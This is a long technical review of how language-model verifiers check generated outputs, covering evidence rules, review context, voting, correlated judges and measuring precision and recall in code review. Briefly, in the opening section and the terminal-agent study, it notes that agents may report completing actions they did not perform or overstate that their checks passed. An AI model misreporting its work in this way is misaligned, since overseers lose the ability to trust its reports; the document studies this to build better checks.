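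A verifier also needs a rule for which evidence to trust. Veritas gives its coding agent a list of evidence and a rule that the final state of the environment outranks what the agent being checked says about its own work. An agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it, and only the database shows what happened. In one customer service task, the Veritas verifier rejected a run in which the database recorded no identity check. A verifier written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the same run because the conversation contained a date of birth.

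When Zhang and colleagues removed this list, agreement with the official verdicts on SWE-bench Verified fell from a kappa of 0.741 to 0.579, mainly because the number of candidates without any verdict rose from 15 to 46 out of 435. Among candidates that received a verdict, kappa fell only from 0.807 to 0.779. On the customer service benchmark τ²-bench, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.726, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

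### Requirements

Some requirements never appear in the text of a task. For example, a company's policy may require an agent to ask for confirmation before it issues a refund and to report back afterwards. Veritas looks up such rules in its library. When Zhang and colleagues removed the library, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.472, a drop far larger than the variation between runs.

A missing rule can make a verifier reject a correct output as well as accept a wrong one. In another τ²-bench task, a verifier written by Claude Code rejected a correct booking that included one free bag. With the Veritas additions, Claude Code found a rule linking the baggage allowance to membership, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

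However, more requirements can make a verifier too strict. When the researchers kept the library and the evidence list but removed the nine principles for writing checks, kappa fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with none of the three additions. The agent had turned the extra information into extra checks, which rejected correct work. Under the principles, the agent should judge the outcomes a task requires and accept any choice the task leaves open. A team that gives its verifier a long policy document probably needs a similar instruction.

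To handle ambiguous requirements, VERA makes a second call to rate how ambiguous the task is, and lowers the score of reasoning that ignores the ambiguity. Without this step, the probabilities in the table above fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points, with the largest drop on writing functions.

### The generator's conversation

A model that reviews its work in the session that produced it can see the instructions, its intermediate reasoning and its earlier decisions, which may make the result look right. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) proposed giving the reviewer only the finished work in a fresh context. The experiment reused the 30 items and 150 planted errors from the study of repeated reviews in the previous section. The errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the items, reviewed each one in four ways, three times each.

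| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work only, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Whole conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Original request and finished work, fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Whole conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These are averages over individual reviews, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns. As in the earlier study, a report of a real flaw counted as false if nobody had planted the flaw.

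The first version of the report clearly favored the fresh session, but it covered only the first of the three runs. In that run, F1 was 37.2% in a fresh session and 25.7% in the same session. In the second run, F1 was higher in the same session, at 28.6% compared with 25.0% in a fresh one.

Song audited the records of all 900 sessions in the combined experiments for a follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026). In the third run of same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run. The table shows the averages for the remaining runs, and the difference between 28.6% and 27.1% could easily be chance. Including the third run would have made the same-session average 24.5%, so the conclusion depends heavily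 on the exclusion. The other records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified.

A review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session, and this difference remained significant after the audit. But the prompt for the second review included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported and score lower, even if its new findings were useful.

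Counting the different errors that two reviews find together avoids this problem. In the first run, a same-session review and its repeat found 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh-session reviews found between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song combined. It is therefore less certain that a second review benefits from a fresh session than it appears from the F1 scores.

The fresh-session reviews may also have scored too low because many were in English. The material and the same-session reviews were in Korean, and the scoring program compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. The reviewers searched for errors instead of judging listed candidates, so the experiment does not measure t and f.

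Separate contexts also helped in a system for editing 3D scenes, described in *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6-luna edited a program that draws a scene, while a verifier compared each image with a target and criticized it. The system normally clears the verifier's context between rounds. When the generator and verifier shared one memory instead, two measures of the difference between the final image and the target rose by 12.7% and 23.7% across 280 tasks.

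The generator, by contrast, needed its message history. When Ma and colleagues cut it from 24 recent messages to three, the same measures rose by 48.5% and 79.0%. The shared memory changed the input to both models, so its effect may not come from the verifier alone.

A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little computation. Song estimates that reviewing the finished work takes about 5,000 tokens, while a typical session that produces such work uses more than 50,000. If the conversation contains a fact the verifier needs, such as a user's decision to accept a known limitation, the pipeline can pass on only that fact.

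#### Withholding the original request

Song also ran fresh-session reviews with three models from other companies. Each reviewed the work with and without the original request.

| Reviewer | Precision with request | Precision without | Recall with request | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.4% | 31.5% | 21.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 29.2% | 24.9% | 29.3% |
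| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 34.2% | 20.0% | 23.9% |

Without the request, recall was higher for all four models and precision was slightly lower for three. F1 rose by 4.8 points for Claude, 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. None of these changes is firmly established. Claude's gain narrowly missed statistical significance, Song did not test the other three changes, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing.

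A reviewer that sees the request may focus on compliance and overlook other flaws. Most of the planted errors were these other flaws, such as wrong facts and contradictions, which a reviewer can catch without seeing the request. The result therefore shouldn't carry over to tasks like the airline booking, where the correct verdict depends on a rule. A team concerned about both kinds of error could run one check with the requirements and one without.

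#### Adding a review by another model

One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, neither given the request, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common.

Much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 items with complete data. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair found only two more errors. Song also repeated the comparison with published verdicts from another benchmark, where a mixed pair of older models caught about as many wrong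 answers as two checks by the same model.

Which reviewer did better also depended on the material. On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%.

A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false reports by the other companies' models to gaps in the models' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer had flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from the model's training data. Access to current documentation would let a verifier check such claims before rejecting the work.

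### Earlier verdicts

Showing a verifer another verifier's verdict can undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), and the pipeline keeps only candidates that both accept. If their errors are independent, the pipeline keeps 81% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. Now suppose the second verifier sees the first verdict, repeats it half the time, and judges independently otherwise. The pipeline then keeps 85.5% of correct candidates and 5.5% of wrong ones. The ratio t/f for the pipeline falls from 81 to about 16, compared with 9 for a single verifier.

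In a pilot that Song mentions, a verifier and a supervising model could see the conclusions of earlier steps, and they only confirmed them. It is safer to pass on the evidence behind an earlier verdict, such as the output of a failing test, and leave out the verdict. A second verifier can then check the evidence and reach its own conclusion.

### Wrong drafts in the context

Even a draft that the model knows to be wrong can affect what it writes next. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems together with one or two incorrect solutions. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem again. Accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open models. On 21 fairly hard problems from a 2025 math competition, one wrong draft had these effects:

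| Model | Accuracy with no draft | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% |

Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models were much less accurate in most tests than they were with no draft. Recognizing the error for themselves helped some models but not others. GPT-OSS-20B was right only 34% of the time on the competition problems even when it had correctly rejected the draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases, and sometimes did better than with no draft.

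Models that see a wrong draft can reuse parts of it in later attempts without copying it outright. Cheng and colleagues found this in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can compare the structure of the answers, and those written after a wrong draft resembled the draft's structure more closely than those written without one.

These experiments measure the quality of new answers, so they don't show that seeing a wrong draft makes a verifier more likely to accept it. They are more relevant to pipelines that send rejected candidates back for repair. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, accuracy declined from round to round, while voting over independent answers improved it. A pipeline whose model is prone to this decline should therefore start some new attempts from the original question alone.

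Cleaning up the draft first can also help. Cheng and colleagues had models either revise the draft or keep only its useful steps. On the competition problems, revising raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 21% to 62%, and keeping only the useful steps raised it to 46%. The gains varied across models and tasks, and both methods at least doubled the compute needed for each answer.

### Judging the candidate or answering first

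A verifier might be less easily misled by a draft if it produces its own answer first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested a version of this idea on two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. About 42% of the entries they checked by hand in each dataset had a wrong formula. They then compared two ways of using a model to find the errors. The model either judged the existing formula directly or wrote a new formula without seeing the old one and then judged its own.

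Direct judging worked better, averaged over three models and three datasets: 93.3% of the formulas approved this way were correct, compared with 84.3% when the models judged their own formulas. The third dataset was a control whose existing formulas were all correct, so direct judging could not approve a wrong one. Without the control, the figure for direct judging is about 90%.

It is fairer to compare the two methods by how much human checking they leave. With the best settings for Gemma 4, a person would have to check 35% of the FOLIO entries after direct judging to make 95% of the dataset correct, and 61% after regeneration. On MALLS, the figures were 23% after direct judging and 29% after regeneration.

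In FOLIO, Gemma 4 called only about 3% of correct formulas wrong. It approved about half of the entries, and more than 97% of those were correct. These figures imply a t of roughly 0.85 and an f below 0.04, with most of the remaining correct formulas marked "uncertain". Neutral instructions gave better results than telling the model to doubt the formula, or to assume it was wrong until a search for flaws had failed.

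Regeneration probably did worse because the model had to judge its own mistakes. SocREval, one of the older evaluators that Li and colleagues examined, had a similar problem. It writes its own reference answer and scores the candidate against it, so a mistake that appears in both can make the candidate look correct. Of the errors that Li and colleagues attributed to this practice, 97% were high scores for wrong reasoning.

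Neither result rules out a verifier that solves the problem independently and then weighs both answers against outside evidence. Brunello and colleagues discarded the original formula instead of comparing it with the new one, and Li and colleagues did not test SocREval without its reference answer. For now, direct judging is the better default, partly because it takes less compute.

### Testing context on one's own data

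The experiments above give conflicting results about requirements and mostly measure something other than t and f, so a team should test the effect of context on its own candidates. It needs a labeled sample from its own generator, perhaps 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates. For each kind of context, the sample should include some candidates that can't be judged correctly without it, such as a false report that only another file can refute. The team must store the labels where the verifier cannot read them. In Song's experiment, the GPT-5.4 reviewer could open files in its working directory, and no record remains of which directory that was.

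The baseline should be a fresh session with the candidate and the least evidence needed to judge it. Each further test adds one kind of context while the model, instructions and decision rule stay the same. For every test, the team records t, f, the share of candidates that received no verdict, and the cost. If the verifier can answer "cannot tell", the team should count those answers separately before applying the decision rule, because they show where more evidence might help.

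Each version should judge the same candidates, so the team can see which verdicts changed. Suppose that, on a sample of 100 correct candidates, adding the repository turns 14 rejections into acceptances and 4 acceptances into rejections. Then t rises by 0.10. If the repository made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The team should also repeat each test, since the fresh-session F1 in Song's three runs ranged from 23.7% to 37.2%. Repeated verdicts on one candidate are not independent, so the team should average them before comparing versions.

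Kinds of context that help separately may not help together, as happened with the Veritas rules when the writing principles were missing. So the team should also test the final combination, using candidates it did not use to choose among the options.

The decision then depends on the base rate and on how much time a real fault saves and a false alarm wastes. Suppose that showing the verifier the generator's reasoning raises t from 0.80 to 0.90 and f from 0.10 to 0.25. On the list with 40 real faults and 60 wrong reports, this delivers 4 more real faults and 9 more false alarms. At the earlier values of 110 minutes saved per real fault and 15 wasted per false alarm, the change saves 440 minutes and wastes 135. If only 10 of the 100 reports were real, it would save 110 minutes and waste about 200, so the team should leave the reasoning out.

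## Which model should verify and whether repeated votes help

Two models given the same candidates and evidence can have very different values of t and f. As with the bug filters compared earlier, accuracy is a poor way to choose between them.

### Verifier gain

Suppose a generator answers 90% of questions correctly. A verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it does not raise precision. A verifier with t = 0.85 and f = 0.20 is right only 84.5% of the time, yet 97.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. Verifier gain, the precision of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, ranks the two properly because it is zero for the first and 7.5 percentage points for the second.

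*When Does Verification Pay Off?* introduced this measure to predict the benefit of sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The researchers tested it on every pairing of 12 generators with 12 verifiers. The generator had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the last attempt counted if the verifier rejected them all. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. A team can therefore compare verifiers by having each check one batch of labeled answers, without running the full sampling process.

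The prediction is too optimistic when questions differ in difficulty, unless the team calculates precision for each question and averages the results. In the earlier example of easy and hard programming tasks, the predicted gain from pooled figures is 28 points, but the actual gain with unlimited sampling is only 16. Verifier gain also ignores correct candidates that the verifier rejects, so it is a poor measure when the pipeline's output is a list of bug reports.

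### Self-checking and verifiers from other families

The same study compared how models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. It covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and competition math to general knowledge.

Average gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted wrong answers more often when those answers came from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly less often when they came from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and across families the gain fell as similarity rose. Reasoning training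 made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but it lowered their gains from checking their own.

The researchers suggest that some reasoning models already check themselves while they answer, which leaves little for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained little from self-checking, which fits this explanation. But a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake, and with only four model families, other differences between them could explain the small gains.

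A strong model may do better at checking other families' answers than its own partly because the average across other families includes many generators weaker than itself. Weaker generators have more room to improve, and their mistakes are easier to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, adjusted for the verifier, the generator and the dataset. It still found that every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, so the bias toward a model's own mistakes seems to be real.

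Self-checking is more useful when the model can gather new evidence. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line, where they can run tests and inspect files. The researchers recreated the state in which each agent had first produced a complete solution, graded it with the official tests, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

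The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. On average they passed 90% of correct solutions but detected only 61% of wrong ones, so t was 0.90 and f was a little under 0.39. Of the solutions that passed, 52% were correct. These rates imply that about 31% of the first complete solutions were correct and that the verifier gain was around 20 points. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and their accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. An agent should therefore be allowed to check its own work, but its report that the checks passed is weak evidence that the work is correct.

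### Strong generators and cheap verifiers

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues on math, knowledge and reasoning problems suggest that using a cheap model to check a strong model's answers, as a team might do to save money, often achieves little.

Verifiers recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct candidate that disagrees.

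The strength of the generator mainly affected f, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. When Qwen2.5-72B checked math solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, whereas a strong generator made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

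The effect on verifier gain is large. Suppose the weak generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 85% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones (f = 0.32). Precision is then 64%, a gain of 24 points. Suppose the strong generator is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones (f = 0.83). Precision is then 82%, a gain of only 2 points. If f had stayed at 0.32, the gain would have been 12 points, so the strong generator's harder-to-detect mistakes reduce the gain by 10 points.

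Zhou and colleagues also compared a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o. The two produced similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators, but those gains were small, at most about 10 points. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators. On one set of fairly easy math problems, verification by GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

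All of these models are old, but two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before their verdicts also recognized correct answers more easily on easy problems and had more trouble detecting errors from strong generators. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models, on proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

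The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average. Their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed from the larger models' by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing step itself and then accepted the proof as though the step had been there. A modest gap in balanced accuracy can thus hide a large gap in f, the rate that limits repeated sampling.

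### When a majority vote helps

When a single verdict is unreliable, taking the majority of several works well if their errors are independent. For example, if a verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates (t = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), a majority of three votes accepts 90% and 22%, which raises t/f from 2.7 to 4.1.

But a model that wrongly accepts an answer once will probably accept it again. Iyengar therefore gives each candidate its own probability of being accepted in a single vote. Majority voting pushes the candidate's chance of passing toward 1 if that probability is above one half and toward 0 if it is below, whether or not the verdict is right.

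Let T_k be the share of correct candidates that a majority of k votes accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones. Compared with a single vote, k votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting lowers the ceiling only when it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

An example with Iyengar's probabilities shows that repeated votes can either help or hurt. The example has 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. Of the wrong answers, 36 are plausible, and each vote accepts each of them with probability 0.75. The other 24 are obviously wrong, and each vote accepts each of them with probability 0.05. In one case, the correct answers are clear-cut, so every vote accepts the same 36 and rejects the other 4. In the other case, they are borderline, so each vote accepts each of them with probability 0.6.

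| Votes | Wrong answers accepted | Clear-cut correct answers accepted | Precision | Borderline correct answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 36 | 56.1% | 24.0 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 30.5 | 36 | 54.1% | 25.9 | 45.9% |
| 9 | 34.2 | 36 | 51.3% | 29.3 | 46.1% |
| Unlimited | 36.0 | 36 | 50.0% | 40.0 | 52.6% |

When the correct answers are clear-cut, extra votes cannot get any more of them accepted, but they let through more of the plausible wrong answers. When the correct answers are borderline, a majority over enough votes accepts all 40 and precision rises, but nine votes raise it by barely a tenth of a point.

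Changing the voting rule can matter more than adding votes. If all three votes must accept an answer, only 15.2 wrong answers pass. Precision then rises to 70% when the correct answers are clear-cut but falls to 36% when they are borderline, because only 8.6 correct answers pass in that case. A team should choose the threshold and the number of votes together, using labeled candidates.

#### Measured votes on MATH-500 and GPQA

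Iyengar tested the condition for harm on published verdicts by eight language models, drawing each vote from one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Because the factor is larger for wrong answers, the condition holds when all the answers are pooled.

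The extra votes did little harm in practice, but they mostly wasted money. Although nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, the average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and the pipeline's success rate changed by no more than 0.3 points.

On GPQA's science questions, a majority of nine votes accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct answers than a single vote did. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 57% to 64%. Success improved by 1.2 points with four sampled answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. More of the wrong answers on GPQA must have been rejected by most of the models, so the majority vote removed them.

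Before paying for repeated votes in production, a team can test whether they help by collecting several verdicts on each candidate in a labeled sample and counting how many wrong candidates win a majority. If most of the wrong candidates that pass a single vote also win a majority, more votes of the same kind won't remove them.

#### Votes that ask different questions

Voting helps more when the checks look for different faults. Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for a set of prompts that would help small models judge proofs. The resulting system makes 12 calls per proof. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different prompt, such as one that checks each step in turn or one that examines how the proof applies known theorems. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it.

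On one of the three datasets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with or above the two frontier models. The set also helped the other small models, although the search had tuned it on only one of them, GPT-OSS-120B. It reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, which a stricter prompt alone would not do. Some of the strict prompts from an earlier stage of the search wrongly rejected more than a third of correct proofs. However, making 12 calls to a small model saves money only if each costs less than a twelfth of the price of one call to a large model.

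### How much a panel of different models adds

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their votes are less independent than they might seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

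Kohli summarized the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel contains

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation between models was 0.39 on the main dataset, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five were equivalent to about 2.0, and no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6 (1/0.39) at that correlation. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

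The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the three datasets. On the main one, it was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best model, and it trailed the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because Kohli identified the best one using the same answers that the comparison uses. People often disagree about the sentences in these datasets, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Even so, a team with a labeled sample would probably do better to find its best verifier than to assemble a panel of nine.

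More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one point above the three models' average. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers, because a wrong reference answer marks every model that chose correctly as wrong.

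Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped much less between frontier models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier models alone, because the small models were often wrong. On a harder set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The number of effective votes measures how much errors overlap, which alone isn't enough to predict which panel will be most accurate.

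Models did not accept or reject single candidates in either experiment, so neither experiment measured t and f directly. But the results are consistent with Song's comparison of reviewers in the previous section, where much of the benefit of using a second company's model may have come from that model being the better reviewer.

### Choosing among the available models

If a clearly stronger model is available, it is usually the best verifier, and one call per candidate is a sensible start. But the team should first test that model on the whole task in a single pass, which may do as well for the same money. Having a weaker model generate candidates and the stronger one check them is more attractive for bug reports, because checking a report usually takes less work than searching the code.

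When the verifier is about as strong as the generator, the better default is a model from another family, run in a fresh session with access to evidence, because the generator and models from its own family are more likely to accept the generator's mistakes. Models of similar strength can also differ in strictness. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 was strict about coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive. On research tasks the pattern reversed. A team therefore has to measure t and f on its own task, and should add votes only if a labeled sample shows that they prevent more harm than they cause.

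A verifier much weaker than the generator should not give the overall verdict on hard problems. It will tend to miss the generator's subtler mistakes, and if it is asked the same question again, it will repeat many of its own mistakes. It can still do narrow checks, such as confirming that a quoted line exists or that a source contains a stated figure, and using varied prompts may make it good enough for broader ones. If its verifier gain on the generator's real output is still close to zero, the team should use the generator's single pass and spend the money on tests or better evidence.

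## Measuring precision and recall of the whole pipeline

A team can estimate a pipeline's precision by labeling a few hundred items. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on faults that nobody has found.

### The labeling procedure

The team should store every candidate, including the ones the verifier rejects, and then work through four steps:

1. Label a random sample of candidates from before the check, without showing the labelers the verdicts.
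2. Compare the labels with the verdicts to calculate the base rate, t and f.
3. Label a separate random sample of rejected candidates to estimate how many correct ones the check discarded.
4. Label a random sample of what users receive, after any merging, ranking or rewriting.

The third step is needed because the first sample contains few wrong rejections. With 200 labeled candidates, a base rate of 20% and a t of 0.9, the verifier would reject only about four correct candidates.

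A team that labels only delivered items can't tell how much the verifier lowers recall. On the earlier list of 100 bug reports, the strong verifier and the stricter one had the same precision, but the stricter one rejected 22 real faults and the strong one only 4.

The labels contain errors. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers sorted 60 comments by an automated code reviewer into reports of a known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Pairs of developers agreed on the label for 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on the pair. At least two people should therefore label each item and discuss any disagreement.

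### Estimating how many correct items were lost

Suppose the verifier rejected 1,000 candidates. The team labels 100 of them at random and finds that 5 were correct. The best estimate is that the check discarded 5% of 1,000, or 50 correct candidates. The Wilson formula, which works well for small counts, gives a 95% interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

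Here p is 0.05, n is 100 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the check probably discarded between 22 and 112 correct candidates. Even if all 100 labeled candidates had been wrong, the check could still have discarded as many as 37 correct ones.

Suppose the verifier also accepted 300 candidates, and the team labels them all and finds 240 correct. Then t is 240/290, or 0.83, but it could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.92. The false accept rate f is 60/1,010, or 0.06, and barely changes across that range. The team therefore knows f quite well but can't tell whether the verifier rejects a twelfth of the correct candidates or a third.

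Labeling 400 rejected candidates and finding 20 correct would narrow the range to between 33 and 76. If the verifier gives scores, the team may need fewer labels if it samples more heavily near the threshold and weights the results. For example, 200 rejected candidates might score just below the threshold and 800 far below it. If the team labels 50 from each group and finds 8 correct in the first and 1 in the second, the estimated number of correct candidates among all 1,000 is 200 × 8/50 + 800 × 1/50, or 48. Without the weights, 9 correct out of 100 would give an estimate of 90.

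Labeling errors matter a lot here because nearly all rejected candidates are wrong. If labelers mark 2% of wrong candidates as correct, about two of the five "correct" candidates are actually wrong, and the true loss is closer to 30 than 50. A second person should recheck those five, along with some of the other 95 in case the labelers also marked correct candidates as wrong.

### Recall without a complete list of faults

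The pipeline's recall is t times the generator's recall, and the generator's recall depends on how many real faults exist. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real codebase, so a team has to use a substitute.

| Substitute list | What it misses | Likely effect on measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Natural faults, which may be subtler | Often too high |
| Past incidents | Faults that reviewers caught, and faults nobody has noticed yet | Too low if the faults that escaped review were harder than average |
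| Pooled findings of several systems | Faults that every system missed | Too high, especially for systems that contributed to the pool |
| Issues people already confirmed | Faults that people overlooked | Depends on whether the pipeline looks for the same things as people |

#### Planted errors

A team that plants errors knows exactly how many there are and where. However, Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, acknowledges in its overview *AI code review benchmarks* that injected issues may differ from the defects developers naturally write. Reports of real flaws that nobody planted would also look like false alarms, as in Song's experiments. Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring recall than precision.

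#### Past incidents

Pereira and colleagues started from bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had fixed. They used the version history to find the pull request that introduced each bug, and asked code reviewers to review it. The main test set has 174 pull requests with one known bug each. The best systems found about a third of the bugs.

The original reviewers missed all of these bugs, so the set probably contains more hard cases than a typical change. But a model had removed bugs it classified as not preventable by careful review, which makes the set easier. Overall recall also depends on the mix of severities. GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones, so a team should report recall separately for each severity.

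A list with one known bug per change can't show how many false alarms a system raises. Qodo points this out about a similar test by Greptile, another vendor, in which unrelated false positives don't affect the score. A reviewer could do well on such a test by commenting on everything.

#### Issues people already confirmed

OpenAI tested its code reviewer on comments that an earlier version had made and people had confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues note that such a test can't show whether new findings are correct. The test also omits problems the earlier version missed, so it may favor a later version that misses the same ones.

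Comments by human reviewers avoid that problem, but models have low recall when measured against them. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight models, given only the changed lines and a short summary, raised 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), four review tools caught 20% to 32% each and 41.5% together. But two annotators who checked 92 of the tools' comments judged 84% of them useful, so much of the low recall seems to come from people and tools raising different issues.

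### AACR-Bench

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a pooled list of issues in 200 pull requests from 50 open-source projects in ten programming languages. They took 391 issues from the original human reviews and had six models, running in two review systems, look for more. More than 80 engineers then checked the results, with at least two people labeling each comment. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505.

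The pool is far from complete. The six models together found only 31 of the 391 issues from the human reviews, or 8%. If models and people searched independently, the 1,145 issues that the models found would also be about 8% of all issues, so the total would be more than 14,000. That estimate is surely too high, because people and models tend to look for different things, but the true total is probably still much higher than the 1,505 issues in the pool.

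A generated comment counts as correct if its line numbers overlap with those of a listed issue and a model, Qwen3-235B, classifies the two as the same concern. Any other comment counts as wrong, even if it describes a real fault missing from the list, so the precision figures below are probably too low. The first four rows come from the original paper and the last four from the OpenCodeReview experiment by Li and colleagues.

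| Model | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One block of changed lines at a time | 8.7% | 42.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, with a check of each issue | 39.9% | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | One block of changed lines at a time | 7.0% | 47.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Code, with a check of each issue | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
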